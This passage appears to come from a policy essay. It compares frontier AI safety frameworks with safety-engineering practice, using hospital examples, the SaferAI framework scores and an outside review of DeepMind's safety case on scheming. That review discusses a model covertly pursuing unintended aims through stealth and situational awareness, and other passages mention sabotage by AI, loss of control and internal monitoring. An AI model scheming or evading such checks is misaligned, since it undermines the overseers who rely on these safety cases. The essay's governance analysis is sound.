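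Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Under the policy, the company may pause outside the two scenarios, but an outsider could not have predicted from it when that would happen.

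### A framework beside a safety plan

The table compares the illustrative X-ray plan with the two frameworks that companies revised most recently.

| Item | X-ray plan | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| System definition | One model version, its queue, users and operating conditions | All publicly released models, and internal ones that pose significantly more risk | A model or version, with the tools people are likely to add |
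| Hazards | An X-ray showing a collapsed lung stays unread for over two hours | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and loss of control |
| Risk criteria | At most 0.25 patients harmed a year | Company's judgement that benefits justify the risks | Company's judgement that residual risk is acceptable |
| Safeguards | Waiting limit; a radiologist reads every image | Filters, access controls, security, internal monitoring | Security levels and safeguards in use, with a safety case at critical levels |
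| Monitoring | Monthly count with a trigger at six misses in 50 | Risk Report every three to six months | Repeated early-warning tests, monitoring after release |
| Changes | Impact analysis and retesting | Extra analysis when a released model is significantly more capable | New assessment if added capability could undermine the earlier justification |
| Responsibilities | Three signatories, each able to hold up release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide | "The appropriate governance function" decides |

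These frameworks still take the context of use into account. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model could fall below that threshold when a customer chats with it and above it when Anthropic uses it to help build its successor.

These plans cover only a few extreme hazards. The companies leave ordinary errors to other policies, so a model could misjudge heart attacks every day and stay below every threshold. That division is reasonable, but a customer who reads "acceptable risk" in a framework could easily think the term covers more than it does.

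Lawmakers and developers do not agree on what counts as severe harm. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic gives no figure and refers to existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. An accident that killed 200 people would therefore meet SB 53's threshold but not OpenAI's.

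Anthropic and Google may also consider other companies' models when they judge a risk. If a rival already offers the same dangerous help with weaker safeguards, one more model adds less risk. This argument has some force for misuse, since an attacker can choose between suppliers. It has little force for sabotage inside a company, because a competitor's poor safeguards do not reduce that risk. Such comparisons can also lower standards everywhere if each company measures itself against the others. Anthropic limits this danger somewhat by requiring its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to approve any decision that rests largely on such a comparison.

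The plans resemble those of older industries more closely in their safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, arranges safeguards by stage, much as a railway plan follows the life cycle. Researchers first keep models in isolated computing environments. The company then tests and closely monitors them in internal use, and adds protections against large-scale misuse at release.

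Anthropic's reports have also moved towards the form of a safety case. The part of its *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims and lists their limitations. It also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model. That review may catch mistakes, but it cannot replace an independent assessor. The policy requires outside review only if the Trust asks for it, or if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits important information.

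The frameworks change quickly. Between 24 February and 8 July 2026, Anthropic issued five versions of its framework and twice changed its threshold for automated AI research, which it said had proved hard to define in measurable terms. The hospital's safety lead would have needed the assessor's agreement to change the acceptable miss rate twice in a few months. Anthropic does publish every version with the changes marked, so outsiders can at least follow the revisions.

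### Scores for twelve frameworks

In December 2025, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

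| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for risks nobody had listed. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The plans often qualified important steps, such as a pause in development, with phrases like "may consider", so a reader could not tell what the company would do or who could veto it.

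The percentages depend on the criteria, which came from a risk management framework that one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had helped to propose. A company with a different but sound method could lose points. The scores also measure only whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. Anthropic and Google have revised their frameworks since the scoring, but the low marks for risk tolerance still look deserved because neither company's rules for accepting risk include a numerical limit.

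### The outside review of DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) tests the safety argument for a particular model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scoring a framework does not do. Scheming means covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend. Google DeepMind had argued that a model would need both stealth and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming, and that its tests showed Gemini lacked the necessary level of these abilities.

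The six reviewers came from SaferAI, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and City St George's, University of London. Each worked about one day a week for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for breaking a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence and then looking for doubts that could overturn the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then formed its own understanding of the system, worked out how harm could arise, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-arguments.

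It was unclear exactly what system the safety case covered. It might have been the language model alone, or the model with its tools, memory and protective filters. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could have meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. A fault in the model would reach much further if it were deployed across the whole company.

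The case also lacked a risk target. It did not define "severe harm", and in other work DeepMind had left society to decide what was severe. The reviewers had to supply their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. DeepMind also did not estimate the risks left by the doubts it had raised, or explain why those risks were acceptable.

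The case also did not state the conditions under which it would cease to hold. This omission matters more for AI than for a railway signal, because the case relies on the AI lacking certain abilities, and developers are working to increase some of them. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case state which observed behaviour would make it invalid. In the hospital's plan, the trigger of six misses serves this purpose.

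They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did poorly on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the tested abilities in real use. They also disputed the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, even though nobody had tried to hide anything.

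The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, had little contact with DeepMind, and judged the safety case as if it supported a release decision, though it may not have. Some of the missing information may exist inside Google. But an independent assessor who cannot tell which system a safety case covers has to reject it, however good the tests are. Google's version 3.1, published ten days before the review, partly addresses reassessment. Once a model reaches a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, Google will repeat its assessment of the remaining risk "periodically", but it does not state an interval.

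### Do the methods of safety engineering fit?

Barrett and colleagues conclude that decisions about models capable of severe harm need to be as disciplined as established safety engineering, with a description of the system, a hazard analysis, risk targets, and evidence about the organisation as well as the product. OpenAI now accepts part of this. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results.

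OpenAI adds that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue that the difficulty starts earlier, in planning. Most AI risk standards were written when AI systems were narrow and require a stated intended use, and methods for anticipating the misuse of frontier models are immature. Some new safety practices may also conflict with established ones.

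The lack of failure data is just as serious. To show that fewer than one answer in a million is dangerous, a developer needs about three million test answers with no dangerous ones, according to the formula for the X-ray test. A model exactly at that limit would still give 100 dangerous answers a day if it handled 100 million daily requests. Customers also keep finding new uses that the test did not cover. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there is no rate to measure. Railways and aviation improved by studying accidents, but it would be unacceptable to wait for an engineered pandemic in order to learn from it.

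These objections rule out numerical failure targets, but most of the rest of safety engineering still applies. Without accident statistics, a developer can still state whether its safety case covers a model's tools, name the person who can stop a release, and write down what would make it test again. It also knows some uses very well, especially its own. Google could state which of its teams use a model internally, for what and under whose supervision. STPA, which the X-ray team used, does not require failure rates. Companies therefore have the least excuse for frameworks that are vague about people and procedures. The scores are consistent with this, since the best practices combined reach 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis.

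### Splitting the work between developer and deployer

Even an excellent framework would not show whether a model can safely triage a hospital's patients, because the developer does not know those patients. The hospital, in turn, cannot test whether the model could help someone make a weapon. A sensible rule is to assign responsibility for each hazard to the party that can both detect it and act on it.

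Suppose the example hospital builds a triage tool on a general language model that it accesses over the internet. The tool reads the nurse's notes on each emergency patient and suggests a level of urgency, which the nurse confirms or changes. Under the AI Act, the hospital is the tool's provider as well as its deployer, because it developed the tool and put it into service under its own name. Annex III lists emergency triage, so the high-risk duties will apply to the hospital from 2 December 2027.

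| Task | Model developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | State which medical uses its terms allow | Limit the tool to suggesting urgency |
| Testing | Test for dangerous capabilities; disclose known weaknesses | Test the tool on its own patients' notes |
| Safeguards | Prevent theft and large-scale misuse | Keep staff able to triage without the tool |
| Changes | Keep a named version available and give notice | Retest before switching versions |
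| Incidents | Trace faults in the model and warn other customers | Protect patients and report what happened |

The split works well for an ordinary error, such as the tool rating a heart attack as minor when a nurse writes "indigestion, sweating, sore jaw". The hospital has to find this fault because only it knows how its nurses write. To show with 95% confidence that the tool underrates fewer than one in 100 patients whose condition cannot wait, the hospital needs 299 such cases without an error. If 400 of these patients arrive each year, that is about nine months' worth. The hospital can take the cases from its archive, holding some back in case it has to repeat the test.

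Responsibility is harder to assign in a poisoning case. A farm worker arrives after breathing in a pesticide that acts on the body much as a nerve agent does. The developer's filter against chemical weapons blocks the nurse's note, so the tool returns nothing for a patient who may need treatment within minutes. The filter has worked as designed, and the hospital's test may not have included such a case. The developer has to explain what its filters block and offer a way to exempt trusted users, as Anthropic's policy allows. The hospital has to treat a missing answer as the highest urgency until a nurse has seen the patient.

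Some faults can go unnoticed by both the hospital and the developer. If the model underrates strokes in patients who speak through an interpreter, each hospital may see two cases a year and suspect nothing. The developer handles requests from every hospital but never learns the diagnoses, and privacy rules may prevent it from keeping the notes. So the contract must provide for pooling confirmed errors across hospitals, as it would for small hospitals' X-ray results.

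All this assumes that the hospital can get such a contract. It is a small customer, and a large developer may offer it only standard terms. The Act entitles the hospital to documentation and a written agreement, but not to a set notice period or the developer's help in tracing a fault. Unless the contract covers both notice and help, the hospital should not use the model to sort emergency patients.
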